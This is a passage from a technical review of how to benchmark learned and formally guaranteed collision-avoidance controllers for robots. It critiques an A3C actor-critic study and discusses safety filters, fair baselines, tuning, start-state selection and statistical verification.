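$$\frac{M-V}{M+5}=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where a run without any collision counts as zero. So the natural rescaling gives a collision probability in which later collisions count for less. A certain collision after five safe steps would appear as 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.99, but as 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9. Garg and colleagues report neither the discount factor nor the formula they used for rescaling.

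The mismatch is general. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that RL tends to favour discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, while planning tends to minimise a cost until the robot reaches a goal. Discounting can distort safety estimates in either direction. In the formula above, it makes distant collisions look less likely. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) describes the opposite effect in methods that learn which states allow a vehicle to reach a target safely. With a discount factor of 0.95, older methods produced sets of these states that were too small, unless training gradually raised the factor towards 1.

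The other 49 obstacles cause a further problem, because a critic trained with them should predict some collision risk even when no obstacle is in view. For example, a policy that survives 80% of 20-second runs, at a constant risk per step, would have a rescaled value of about 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.99. The reference solution for one obstacle, however, is zero over most of the map. An offset of just 0.1 everywhere would produce a mean squared error of 0.01, so the reported error of 0.0053 allows only a smaller one.

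The most likely explanation is that the rescaling removed the constant offset. If Garg and colleagues rescaled the critic's output so that its lowest value on the map became 0 and its highest 1, any such offset would disappear. The low error would then show that the critic ranks positions by danger in about the right order and proportion, but not that its outputs can be used as collision probabilities, which are needed to set, say, a 1% limit on risk.

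### The actor's collisions

The robot follows the actor, so it could be unsafe even if the critic is accurate. Garg and colleagues compared the actor's choice at each position with the optimal action and found large differences. When the obstacle's speed was fixed, the actor sometimes had the robot try to outrun it, although the obstacle was two and a half times as fast. When the speed was random, the actor sometimes moved the robot towards the oncoming obstacle.

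The actor's action can differ from the optimal one without being worse. Where the lowest achievable collision probability is zero, Garg and colleagues treated all actions as equally good and drew no optimal action. Where a collision is certain, the robot's choice of action makes no difference. The researchers therefore measured collisions directly by placing the robot at every position around the obstacle, letting the actor control it for six steps or until it collided, and repeating this 20 times per position. The share of runs with a collision estimates the policy's collision probability from that position, although 20 runs give only a rough figure for each position.

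The actor collided more often than the optimal policy, particularly in the regions where its actions differed most from the optimal ones. The difference between the two maps is the actor's excess collision probability at each starting position, which is the risk that a better policy could have avoided. Garg and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such maps to decide where a learned policy needs a secondary safety policy.

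The six-step test lasts only 1.2 seconds, which is too short to catch some of the worst mistakes. When the robot tries to outrun a fixed-speed obstacle, the obstacle gains 1.5 metres per second on it, or 1.8 metres over the test. If the robot starts 2 metres ahead of the obstacle's front edge, it is still 0.2 metres ahead when the test ends, which counts as survival. But it can no longer get out of the way, because the region of certain collision extends about 0.75 metres in front of the obstacle. The test would therefore miss any collision caused by running straight ahead from a start about 1.8 to 2.5 metres in front of the obstacle. In this respect the published maps make the actor look safer than it was.

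Garg and colleagues do not reduce the maps to a single number. They could easily have averaged the excess collision probability over all positions, and the average would have been much more precise than the estimate at any single point. But it would have depended on the size of the map, since adding distant, harmless positions lowers the average. Without a stated start distribution and a figure calculated for it, nobody can tell whether a later policy does better than this one.

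### Was the actor or the critic at fault?

The actor ran into danger even where the critic's values indicated it. Garg and colleagues suspected that the actor had failed to learn the action that the critic rated highest. To test this, they replaced the actor with a "critic policy", which computes the critic's value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. They then repeated the test from every position.

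With a fixed-speed obstacle, the critic policy collided clearly less often than the actor. With random speeds, it collided only slightly less often, even though the two again chose very different actions. Garg and colleagues concluded that the critic had not learned the optimal collision probability in this case either, perhaps because the obstacles were faster on average and changed speed at every step.

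The fixed-speed result shows that at least part of the actor's shortfall came from the actor itself rather than from the sensor or the training environment, because the critic policy selected better actions with the same LiDAR scans and the same training. For random speeds, replacing the actor hardly helped, so that result does not show that the actor caused most of the shortfall.

The way A3C trains an actor makes such a failure plausible. According to Mnih and colleagues, the algorithm scores what happened over the next $k$ steps with an estimate of the *advantage*,

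$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}r_{t+i}+\gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $r_t$ the reward, and $V$ the critic's prediction. This score drives the actor's updates, and it covers only actions that the actor took. At no point does the algorithm compare all 37 actions and tell the actor which is best, so an action that the actor rarely tries may stay rare even if it is the right one. A3C also rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random, to encourage exploration. Garg and colleagues do not report whether the actor still chose at random in the tests or always took its likeliest action. If it still chose at random, some of the collisions could have come from leftover exploration, and taking the likeliest action might have prevented them without any help from the critic.

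The formula also shows a problem with the test. In A3C, as Mnih and colleagues define it, the critic predicts how well the current policy will do from a given state. It does not give values for separate actions, so one could rank actions with it only by first predicting where each would lead. Garg and colleagues, however, say that they chose A3C because its critic stores a value for every state-action pair and its updates are the same as in Q-learning. Q-learning is a different algorithm, which tries to learn the value of acting optimally from the next step on.

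If the critic was the standard one, it should have predicted the actor's own collisions. In that case, its estimates were wrong, because they matched the optimum while the actor collided more often, and anyone who used them as a warning system would have underestimated the danger. If the critic worked like Q-learning, its closeness to the optimum and the critic policy both make sense. But the algorithm was then a modified A3C, and the diagnosis may not apply to the standard version. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both critics.

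Garg and colleagues also attribute the policies' good performance in practice to the critic's accuracy. This argument is weaker than the one about the actor, because the critic influences the robot only through the actor's training, and their own results show that the actor can still choose much worse actions than the critic would. They also don't report the critic policy's survival rate among 50 obstacles, which would have shown whether its better actions helped in the task the policies were trained for.

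### How much the design matters

The policies were trained with 50 obstacles, but the decisive test used only one, which may explain some of the gap. A policy might reasonably move away from a visible obstacle in a direction that also avoids others likely to be nearby, and the one-obstacle test would count this as an error if it raised the risk from the visible one. However, the training environment had only one obstacle for every 50 square metres. If the obstacles are scattered at random, the robot has between one and two within LiDAR range on average, and exactly one about 30% of the time, so the actor must have met the one-obstacle situation often in training. The critic also learned from the same 50 obstacles, and with fixed speeds it still found safer actions. Testing a second reference policy, trained with one obstacle by the same method, would have shown how much of the gap came from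 the change of environment.

The policy also has to work from LiDAR scans, while the reference solution knows the exact state, but this handicap was probably small. The obstacle's speed is redrawn at random at every step, so past speeds don't help predict the next one, and the robot needs to know only the obstacle's position and heading. A robot directly in the obstacle's path can move clear in half a second, and even at top speed an obstacle needs 1.1 seconds to cover the LiDAR's 5-metre range. Two scans, 0.2 seconds apart, give a rough heading. Garg and colleagues also tried 288 beams instead of 72, as well as larger networks and different shapes, and found no improvement.

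The start of each test run is a more serious worry. The policy needs five scans, which cover 0.8 seconds, but a robot that has just been placed next to an obstacle has only one. Garg and colleagues do not explain how they filled in the other four. If they copied the first scan, the obstacle would have looked stationary, and a policy that had learned to react to movement would have started every run with misleading information. In a six-step run, that could account for many collisions. It would also affect the critic policy, so the comparison between actor and critic is more reliable than the comparison of either with the optimum.

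The study also covers only one algorithm, A3C, and reports one trained policy for each type of obstacle. Garg and colleagues mention that deep RL can be sensitive to its settings and to the random numbers used in training. A second training run might have produced an actor that followed its critic closely, or a critic that was wrong. Other algorithms train their actors differently, so a weakness in A3C's actor is not evidence about deep RL in general.

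These problems mostly concern the size of the gap and its causes. A more modest finding still holds for fixed speeds. A policy that survived 95% of its runs among 50 obstacles could still collide with a single obstacle when the same trained networks contained a safer choice. Survival rates could not have shown this. The paper does not offer enough evidence for its claims that the critic had learned true collision probabilities and that the actor was at fault when speeds were random.

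### Later comparisons

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since supplied some of the missing pieces, putting the comparison of values on a firmer basis. It defines a cost that makes a state's value negative exactly when the system can enter a given target set from that state within the horizon. It then proves that a form of value iteration, the step-by-step updating of values that underlies much of RL, converges to the solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks. Finally, it compares learned values with a numerical solution on a standard problem. Because the theory specifies what the learned value should be, a disagreement is an error in learning or in the numerical solution, and unexplained rescaling cannot hide it.

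Le, Yang and Weintraub (2026), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control Methods for Path Planning*, compare another actor-critic algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, with optimal control. They want a faster method, because optimal control can find ideal paths but often takes too long for real-time decisions. The obstacle is a fixed circular zone, so the problem has none of the uncertainty about movement that made the 2019 test hard. But the vehicle fails if it enters the zone or doesn't get close to its destination. Garg and colleagues' robot had no destination, so their results cannot show how much safety a policy gives up to reach one.

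Members of the New Mexico group soon moved on to problems too large for an exact reference. Hasan, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Escort Teams for Navigation in Crowds*, trained a team of robots to protect another robot as it crossed a crowd whose members react to those around them. They measured the escorts' benefit by how much the protected robot's success rate exceeded that of a robot using an existing avoidance algorithm alone. The 2019 paper had warned that this kind of comparison might not be enough.

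## Which controllers to compare, and on what terms

Suppose that a learned policy collides in 5% of its runs, while a controller with a formal guarantee never collides but takes twice as long to reach the goal. The learned policy might be taking needless risks, or the other controller might be needlessly cautious. With only these two in the test, nobody can tell. A benchmark can separate the explanations if it has four entrants:

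- the bare learned policy
- the same policy behind a safety filter
- a guaranteed controller that involves no learning
- the reference solution

Each pair answers a different question.

| Pair | What the difference between them measures |
|---|---|
| Bare policy and reference solution | The learned policy's excess collision probability |
| Bare policy and filtered policy | The collisions that the filter prevents, and its cost in task performance |
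| Filtered policy and guaranteed controller | What learning adds when both have the same guarantee |
| Guaranteed controller and reference solution | The cost of the formal method's approximations |
| Filtered policy and reference solution | How much a better filter or better training could still gain |
| Bare policy and guaranteed controller | Which of the two to use if a filter is not an option |

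The filtered policy and the guaranteed controller must use the same model and the same safe set if the comparison is to show what learning adds. A predictive controller that drives towards the goal while keeping the filter's fallback available would be a better baseline than the fallback alone. The fallback would be the easiest choice, but one that only brakes is too weak a baseline for a policy that also has to reach a goal.

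A task with a goal needs a second reference solution, because a robot that follows the policy with the lowest collision probability may never move. To judge task performance, the benchmark needs the highest return that any safe policy can achieve.

Researchers who propose a safer learning method often compare it only with ordinary deep RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the safer method should be expected to win such a comparison, and recommends stronger baselines, including a control barrier function filter and a rule-based safety controller.

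The comparison should include two versions of the filtered policy. In the first, engineers add the filter to the finished bare policy, so any difference in the results is due to the filter. In the second, the policy trains with the filter on and can adapt to it. Testing this second policy without its filter would not be a fair test of bare deep RL, because the filter kept it from colliding during training and it had no chance to learn from the penalty for a collision.

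### Three ways to correct an unsafe action

Provably safe RL executes only actions verified as safe, during both training and deployment. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function $\varphi(x,u)$ that equals 1 if the method has verified action $u$ in state $x$, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It accepts an action only if every state that could follow is safe and also has a verified action. A robot that starts with a verified action will therefore have one at every step until the end of the horizon.

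*Action replacement* lets the policy propose an action $u$ and substitutes another if the check fails:

$$u_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}u & \text{if }\varphi(x,u)=1\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The substitute $\psi(x)$ can be a random choice among the verified actions or the output of a failsafe controller.

*Action projection* executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

$$u_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{\hat u}\ \text{dist}(u,\hat u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(x,\hat u)=1.$$

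Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters usually take this form. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive version, in which the solver plans a sequence of actions. Only the first has to be close to the proposed action, and the rest form the escape plan.

*Action masking* prevents the policy from choosing an unverified action in the first place. If the policy picks from a list with probabilities $\pi(u\mid x)$, masking sets the unverified ones to zero and rescales the others:

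$$\pi_m(u\mid x)=\frac{\varphi(x,u)\,\pi(u\mid x)}{\sum_{u'}\varphi(x,u')\,\pi(u'\mid x)}.$$

For example, a policy might brake with probability 0.2, coast with 0.3 and accelerate with 0.5. If accelerating is unverified, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.6 and 0. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the full range, from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$, into the verified range, from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$:

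$$u_{\text{exec}}=(u-u_{\min})\,\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}+v_{\min}.$$

The three forms can treat the same proposal differently. Suppose the robot can accelerate by anything from −1 to 1, the verified range is −0.5 to 0.5, and the policy proposes 0.8. Projection executes 0.5 and masking executes 0.4, while replacement with a random choice could execute anything in the verified range. If the policy proposes 0.2, which is safe, replacement and projection leave it unchanged, but masking still changes it to 0.1.

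These differences affect learning. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the verified range, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few verified actions at the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Their continuous masking requires the verified actions to form a box with the same centre as the full action range, so it excludes some safe actions if the true safe set has another shape.

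### The first test of all three

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three forms. They used two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a simulated quadrotor steady while random disturbances push it around in a vertical plane. They trained five variants of RL algorithms, with ten random seeds for each configuration. All three forms used the same safe set, so a larger safe set could not explain a difference in reward.

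On the quadrotor task, the unfiltered policies kept violating the safety limits during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. The filtered policies never violated them, which was guaranteed if the code was correct, because the proof covered the same model that the simulator ran.

Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty whenever the filter rejected a proposed action. With this penalty, both replacement and projection earned more on average than the unfiltered policies.

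The results also depended on which action the learning algorithm recorded after a correction. In one pendulum test, PPO with continuous actions trained behind a projection filter. The finished policy still needed the filter in 76% of steps if it had learned from the corrected actions, but in practically none if it had learned from its own proposals. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, which isn't true of corrected actions. A benchmark that reports only "PPO with projection" therefore omits a choice that can determine the result.

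Neither task has a moving obstacle, so the ranking may not hold for tasks with moving obstacles. Krasowski and colleagues say that barrier functions are especially hard to find when obstacles move. For predictive projection, they knew of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee, because the terminal safe set may then change with time. Replacement with a failsafe controller is probably the easiest of the three to adapt, since it needs only one verified manoeuvre at each step instead of a description of every safe action.

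### Whether a filter has to cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not lower a policy's return. Many researchers had assumed that it must, because a filter takes options away from the policy. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which overrides an action if and only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set.

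A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. The filter also ensures that every executed action is safe, whatever the learner proposes, so the filtered system can't do better than that policy. Its optimal return therefore equals that of the best safe policy. Treating the filter as part of the environment makes the filtered problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such problems also converges on this one.

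The theorem requires a perfect filter that does not change over time and stays in place after training. Every training run must start inside the largest safe set. The dynamics and rewards must stay the same throughout, and the rewards must be bounded. Even then, the result describes the limit in which training finds the best policy for the filtered problem. Deep RL may end with a policy far from the best one, and the theorem does not cover how long training takes.

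The comparison is also only with the best *safe* policy, so an unfiltered policy with a small risk of collision may still get more reward than any filtered one.

When obstacles move randomly, the condition on start states excludes many of them. Oh and colleagues require a collision probability of exactly zero, so their safe set includes only states from which the robot can avoid collision even in the worst case, however unlikely that case is. In the earlier hand-worked example, every gap up to 1.8 metres lies outside the set. The robot's choice of action can still matter a great deal at those gaps, but the theorem doesn't apply.

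In practice, filters are more cautious than a perfect one would be, and some are more cautious than others. Kim and colleagues compared three filters by the states in which each leaves the policy alone. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow its policy for one more update interval and then carry out its backup manoeuvre safely. Another filter, gatekeeper, also checks later switching times and leaves the policy in control if any of them works. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where shielding does. Gatekeeper can also accept the action in other states. For example, a robot may be halfway across a lane with a car approaching. If it brakes after the next interval, it will stop in front of the car, but if it brakes two seconds later, it will stop safely on the far side. Shielding would override the policy here, while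 gatekeeper would leave it in control. If a benchmark tests a policy behind only one filter, readers may therefore attribute the filter's caution to the policy.

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safe RL tasks. A small car had to reach a goal among fixed pillars or drive fast around a circle inside walls. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. A standstill may not be safe among moving obstacles, so this way of building a valid filter doesn't transfer directly to tasks that include them.

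Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, compared filtered policies with a known optimum. In their simplest task, a point on a line can accelerate at up to 1 unit in either direction and is safe while it stays within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so safety and reward conflict, but the best safe policy can be worked out by hand. FAITH has no model of the dynamics, so it learns an estimate of future danger, a filter based on that estimate, and a policy whose actions pass through the filter during training.

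| Controller | Average return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| PPO with a filter that ignores the acceleration limit, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| The same, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

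With an exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the optimum, which is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. FAITH fell short by 1.27. When the policy did not train through the filter, the shortfall rose to 11.08 and some runs became unsafe. This is a good reason to test the filtered policy both with and without training through the filter. However, FAITH's filter learns partly from the policy's runs, so a worse filter may explain some of the difference. The controller in the last row of the table has by far the highest return but no safe runs, so return alone is a poor basis for ranking these controllers.

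FAITH's 100% is a test result, and Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee. They also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot was safe in 99.95% of runs with FAITH, against 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A simpler barrier filter was equally safe but kept only about 90%. There is no optimum to compare these results with for a system of this size.

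### What each controller knows

Unequal information, like that between Garg and colleagues' LiDAR-based policy and their reference solution, can distort a comparison of two controllers.

The clearest evidence of how much such inequalities matter comes from quadrotor flight. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) re-examined the common belief that deep RL follows a flight path better than geometric control, a classical method that calculates thrust and turning moments from the current errors. They found that earlier comparisons had often favoured the learned controller in three ways. Engineers trained the learned controller on the objective that the test measured, but tuned the geometric controller by hand. They also trained the learned controller on the flight paths used in the test, but tuned the geometric controller for hovering. In some studies, only the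 learned controller received proper information about the upcoming path.

Kunapuli and colleagues removed all three advantages by using an automatic search to tune the classical controller's eight settings on the same reward and the same kinds of path, and by letting both controllers see the next ten points of the path. The gap then nearly closed. On an ordinary quadrotor, deep RL scored 14.20 out of 15 and geometric control scored 13.45. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm attached, geometric control scored slightly higher, 13.79 to 13.62.

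In collision avoidance, the equivalent of the path ahead is knowledge of how the obstacles move. A formal method gets this knowledge from a model that gives a top speed or a set of probabilities. A learned policy gets it from training with the obstacles, perhaps over millions of encounters. The model and the training should describe the same obstacles. If the formal method has to allow for speeds up to 4.5 metres per second, a policy trained only with obstacles moving at 2.5 metres per second is solving an easier problem, unless the test includes faster ones.

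Sensing needs more care, because a policy that works from sensors can collide when it doesn't know where the obstacle is or when it knows but chooses badly. Another of Kunapuli and colleagues' experiments shows how to start separating these two causes. The quadrotor with an arm had to catch a ball. One learned controller observed the position and motion of the arm's tip, and a second observed those of the vehicle's centre of mass, as the geometric controller did. With 1.09 seconds to make the catch, the first learned controller caught 100% of the balls, the second 75% and the geometric controller 37%. The last two had the same observation, so it can't explain the difference between them.

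The difference between 100% and 75% is harder to interpret. The arm is rigid, so the tip's position can be calculated from the vehicle's position and orientation. The two learned controllers therefore had much the same information in different forms, and one form was apparently easier to learn from.

A collision benchmark can use the same approach with a real difference in information. The designer trains one policy on sensor readings and another on the true state, using the same algorithm and the same effort. If $p_{\text{sensors}}$ and $p_{\text{state}}$ are their collision probabilities and $p^*$ is the lowest achievable with full knowledge of the state, then

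$$p_{\text{sensors}}-p^*=(p_{\text{sensors}}-p_{\text{state}})+(p_{\text{state}}-p^*).$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 12%, 7% and 4%. Of the 8 percentage points of excess, 5 come from relying on sensors, and 3 remain even when the policy has perfect information. Better sensors could then improve safety more than a better learning algorithm would.

The first term still combines two effects, since a policy may do worse with LiDAR scans than with the true state because the scans leave something out or because their size makes learning harder. Five scans with 72 beams each amount to 360 numbers, while the true state of one obstacle might take four. Separating these effects would require the best possible policy for those sensors. Computing that policy means running dynamic programming over everything the robot might believe about the state, which is feasible only for very small problems.

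The designer can also give the formal method the noisy sensors. A proof that assumes the exact state then no longer applies, but it may be repairable. If the sensors never misplace an obstacle by more than 10 centimetres, for example, the method can treat every obstacle as 10 centimetres larger on all sides, with a similar allowance for errors in speed. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee then also depends on the perception system, and someone has to verify that its errors stay within the stated limits. Running the formal controller once with the true state and once with the sensors shows how much extra caution those limits cause.

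The comparison should also account for what the filter can observe. If a policy sees only LiDAR scans while its filter knows exactly where every obstacle is, the filtered policy has better information than the unfiltered one, and that would explain some of the collisions the filter prevents.

### Action limits, control rate and computing time

All four controllers need the same set of actions. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests with a fixed list of actions, the failsafe controller could still choose values between those on the list, so the filtered policy could take actions that the bare policy could not. This may be sensible engineering, but in a benchmark it makes the filter look better than it is.

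A controller's model should also include the real action limits. The filter in the last two rows of the FAITH table uses a model in which the point can change speed instantly. At the filter's cautious setting, this greatly reduced return, and some runs were still unsafe.

The number of decisions a controller makes per second directly affects safety. An obstacle moving at 4.5 metres per second covers 90 centimetres between decisions at five decisions per second, but only 9 centimetres at fifty. Kunapuli and colleagues ran both their controllers at 50 decisions per second. A benchmark could let a formal method run more slowly if its calculations require it, but the results should then include the effect of the slower rate.

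Simulators often hide computing time, because they pause until each controller finishes calculating. Real pedestrians keep moving, so if a planner needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action, the simulated obstacles should keep moving for those 100 milliseconds. The slowest decision matters more than the average one. Yin and colleagues note that predictive safety filters have a heavy and unpredictable computing load, since they solve an optimisation problem at every step.

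Their own filter avoids this by running a fixed number of solver iterations, with parameters learned by deep RL. They found that about ten iterations were enough for good performance. They also give a test that can certify the learned filter for linear dynamics, but the proof assumes that the solver runs until it reaches the exact optimum. A benchmark therefore has to report speed, collision rate and guarantee for the same configuration. Otherwise it could combine the speed of the ten-iteration version with the certificate of the exact one, and describe a controller that nobody had tested.

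Calculations done in advance are easier to treat fairly, because even a long training run or a slow reachability calculation delays no decision on the road. The benchmark only has to report them in comparable units. Computing hours are a better unit than training steps, because the time per step varies between algorithms. *RobustRLlib* (2026) reports that, on one standard walking task, two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while one million steps of soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, took 1.6 hours on the same type of graphics card. Computing hours also allow training to be compared with a reachability calculation, which has no training steps.

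### Training, tuning and the final policy

An equal training budget can still favour some methods over others. Oh and colleagues gave every method 100,000 steps on the task of reaching a goal. At that point, constrained policy optimization, an established safe RL algorithm, had a much lower return than the others. It caught up when the researchers let it train until it stopped improving. Which result matters depends on whether training is expensive, so it is best to report both.

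If the aim is to compare finished controllers, the training budget should be large enough for every method's performance to level off. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes a practical way to set this budget for algorithms that learn from recorded data. The researchers increased the budget exponentially on a few test datasets, under default and random settings, and chose the smallest budget at which rewards stopped rising.

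Tuning is a larger problem. A deep RL algorithm has many hyperparameters, the settings its designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and network size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites 2018 work by Henderson and colleagues showing that these settings can strongly affect an experiment's conclusions. According to the textbook, if one algorithm gets a long hyperparameter search and another runs with its defaults, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the algorithms. Each method should have a comparable chance to do well, though not necessarily identical settings, and the report should give the range of settings searched, the number of trials and the measure used to pick the winner.

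That last item is important for a safety benchmark because a search that picks the settings with the highest return may well pick an unsafe policy, as the last row of the FAITH table suggests. The search should use the same measure for every entrant, and that measure has to include collisions.

A search range can also be too narrow for one of the methods. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* checks for this by comparing how often the best settings lie near the edge of the range with how often settings in general do. If the best settings are there more often, better ones probably lie outside the range. The median difference in that study was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were wide enough.

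A long hyperparameter search also inflates the winner's score by chance, as choosing among saved policies does. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this effect by running every setting 250 times in each environment to establish which was best, then repeating the selection with fewer runs. With ten or fewer runs, which is common in published work, choosing the best setting separately for each environment overstated performance several times as much as choosing one setting for all of them. The error grows with the number of settings tried, so a learned policy with dozens of hyperparameters will tend to gain more from luck than a classical controller with eight. Retesting the chosen settings on new training runs removes this advantage.

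Formal methods also have settings to tune, such as the planning horizon or the rate at which a barrier function lets the safety margin shrink. Using hand-picked values for these is as unfair as running deep RL with default hyperparameters. But some of a formal method's parameters are assumptions about the world, and these must not be tuned. Lowering the assumed top speed of pedestrians from 2.5 to 1.5 metres per second, for example, will probably make the robot faster and may cause no collisions in a short test, but it weakens the guarantee. The designer should fix such values before the first test, using measurements or the task specification.

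The last decision is which trained policy to benchmark. Garg and colleagues kept the policy with the highest survival rate. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule. They saved each policy at three fixed points near the end of training, compared the three on a separate set of start states, and kept the safest, breaking ties by higher return. They ran the 4,096 test episodes only after making this selection. They repeated the process for three training runs of every method and reported the spread between runs, so that no method was judged on one lucky run.

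## Choosing start states and obstacle behaviour

A benchmark must specify where the robot and the obstacles start each run, and this can change the score as much as the choice of controller. Feng and Sahin give an example with a task called the narrow passage. Two cars approach each other on a stretch of road 20 metres long and 5.6 metres wide, where a stranded vehicle blocks part of one side. Both must reach their goals within 8 seconds without touching the kerb, the stranded vehicle or each other, so one of them must give way early. A single policy controls both cars, and the task has no adversary trying to cause a crash.

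When the cars started at opposite ends of the road, at low speed and facing their goals, the policy succeeded in 99.71% of runs. When the researchers drew the starts uniformly from the whole state space, the same policy succeeded in 5.32%. Most of those starts made success impossible, because some cars faced away from their goals and could not get there in time, and others were heading for an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A car at the top speed of 7 metres per second, braking at the maximum of 2 metres per second squared, needs more than 12 metres to stop. Both cars have to succeed, so one impossible start is enough to make a run fail. The failures include late arrivals as well as crashes.

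A designer could produce any score between 5% and 99.7% by mixing the two kinds of start. Uniform sampling also gives good and bad controllers similar scores. If a collision is unavoidable from 95% of starts, a perfect controller scores only 5 percentage points higher than one that always fails. Comparing each controller with the best achievable result would show which failures were unavoidable, but the narrow passage has ten state variables, too many to compute that result on a grid.

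### Learned and verified volume

Feng and Sahin's method learns a policy and a value function that classifies states as safe or unsafe. They call the share of tested states that a method classifies as safe its *learned volume*. Because a method can classify unsafe states as safe, they also report a *verified volume*, the share of tested states in a set whose safety they have checked by running the policy.

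The check comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. It draws $N$ independent starts from the set that the method classifies as safe, runs the policy from each and counts the failures, $k$. The tester chooses a tolerable unsafe share $\epsilon$ and a small probability $\beta$ of being misled by an unlucky sample. The set passes if

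$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\,\epsilon^{j}\;\le\;\beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. Feng and Sahin set $\epsilon$ to 1% and $\beta$ to $10^{-10}$, so a set passes after about 2,300 runs if none of them fail. If the whole set does not pass, a smaller set of only the states the network rates as safest may still pass.

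Allowing a few failures can enlarge the verified set. In Lin and Bansal's example of three vehicles avoiding one another, an older method could verify only a region in which no sampled run failed. Lowering the assured level of safety from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

The table gives the results for the narrow passage. DeepReachMPC is a later version of DeepReach, and the RL baseline learns its value function and policy by reinforcement learning.

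| Method | Success, realistic starts | Learned volume, realistic starts | Verified volume, realistic starts | Learned volume, all states | Verified volume, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.50% | 0% | 0% | 0.67% | 0% |
| RL baseline | 3.52% | 99.97% | 0% | 13.19% | 0% |
| Feng and Sahin | 99.71% | 100% | 100% | 4.99% | 3.76% |

Judged by learned volume alone, the RL baseline would look nearly as good as Feng and Sahin's method on realistic starts and much better over the whole state space. The contrast was even greater on a second task, in which a quadrotor had to avoid the frame of a gate and stay within speed limits for one second. The RL baseline classified 67.67% of states as safe, but none of its runs succeeded and no part of that set passed the check. Feng and Sahin's method classified 3.73% of states as safe and verified 3.65%.

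Their policy succeeded in only 4.82% of the quadrotor runs, which they attribute to the start states. For example, a quadrotor that starts at rest on its side gets no lift from its rotors, so it falls faster than the vertical speed limit of 2 metres per second after about a fifth of a second. The policy's result is respectable compared with those of two conventional planners, which succeeded in 0.3% and 2.1% of runs, but nobody knows how many of the failed runs could have succeeded with a better policy.

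"Verified" is a strong word for a statistical bound that allows up to 1% of the set to be unsafe. In real use, a robot that often starts in the unsafe part could fail far more than 1% of the time.

### A "false positive rate" of 100%

On realistic starts, Feng and Sahin's policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, yet they report a "false positive rate" of 100%. They count a false positive whenever the network classifies a start as safe and the run then fails. The rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of all failed runs. Since the network had classified every start as safe, the result was

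$$\frac{286}{286+0}=100\%.$$

None of the failed runs began from starts classified as unsafe. A single failure in 100,000 runs would also have given 100%.

Feng and Sahin chose the realistic starts to be safe by construction, so these 286 cases were not strictly missed dangers. The network classified the starts correctly, and the policy then drove badly. DeepReachMPC failed in 97.5% of runs but had a false positive rate of 0% because it never classified a start as safe. Ranking the methods by this rate would put them in exactly the wrong order. The share of supposedly safe starts that ended in failure, here 0.29%, is a far better guide and is also what the verification check measures.

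### Three kinds of start

A benchmark can avoid misleading mixtures by testing three kinds of start and reporting each separately.

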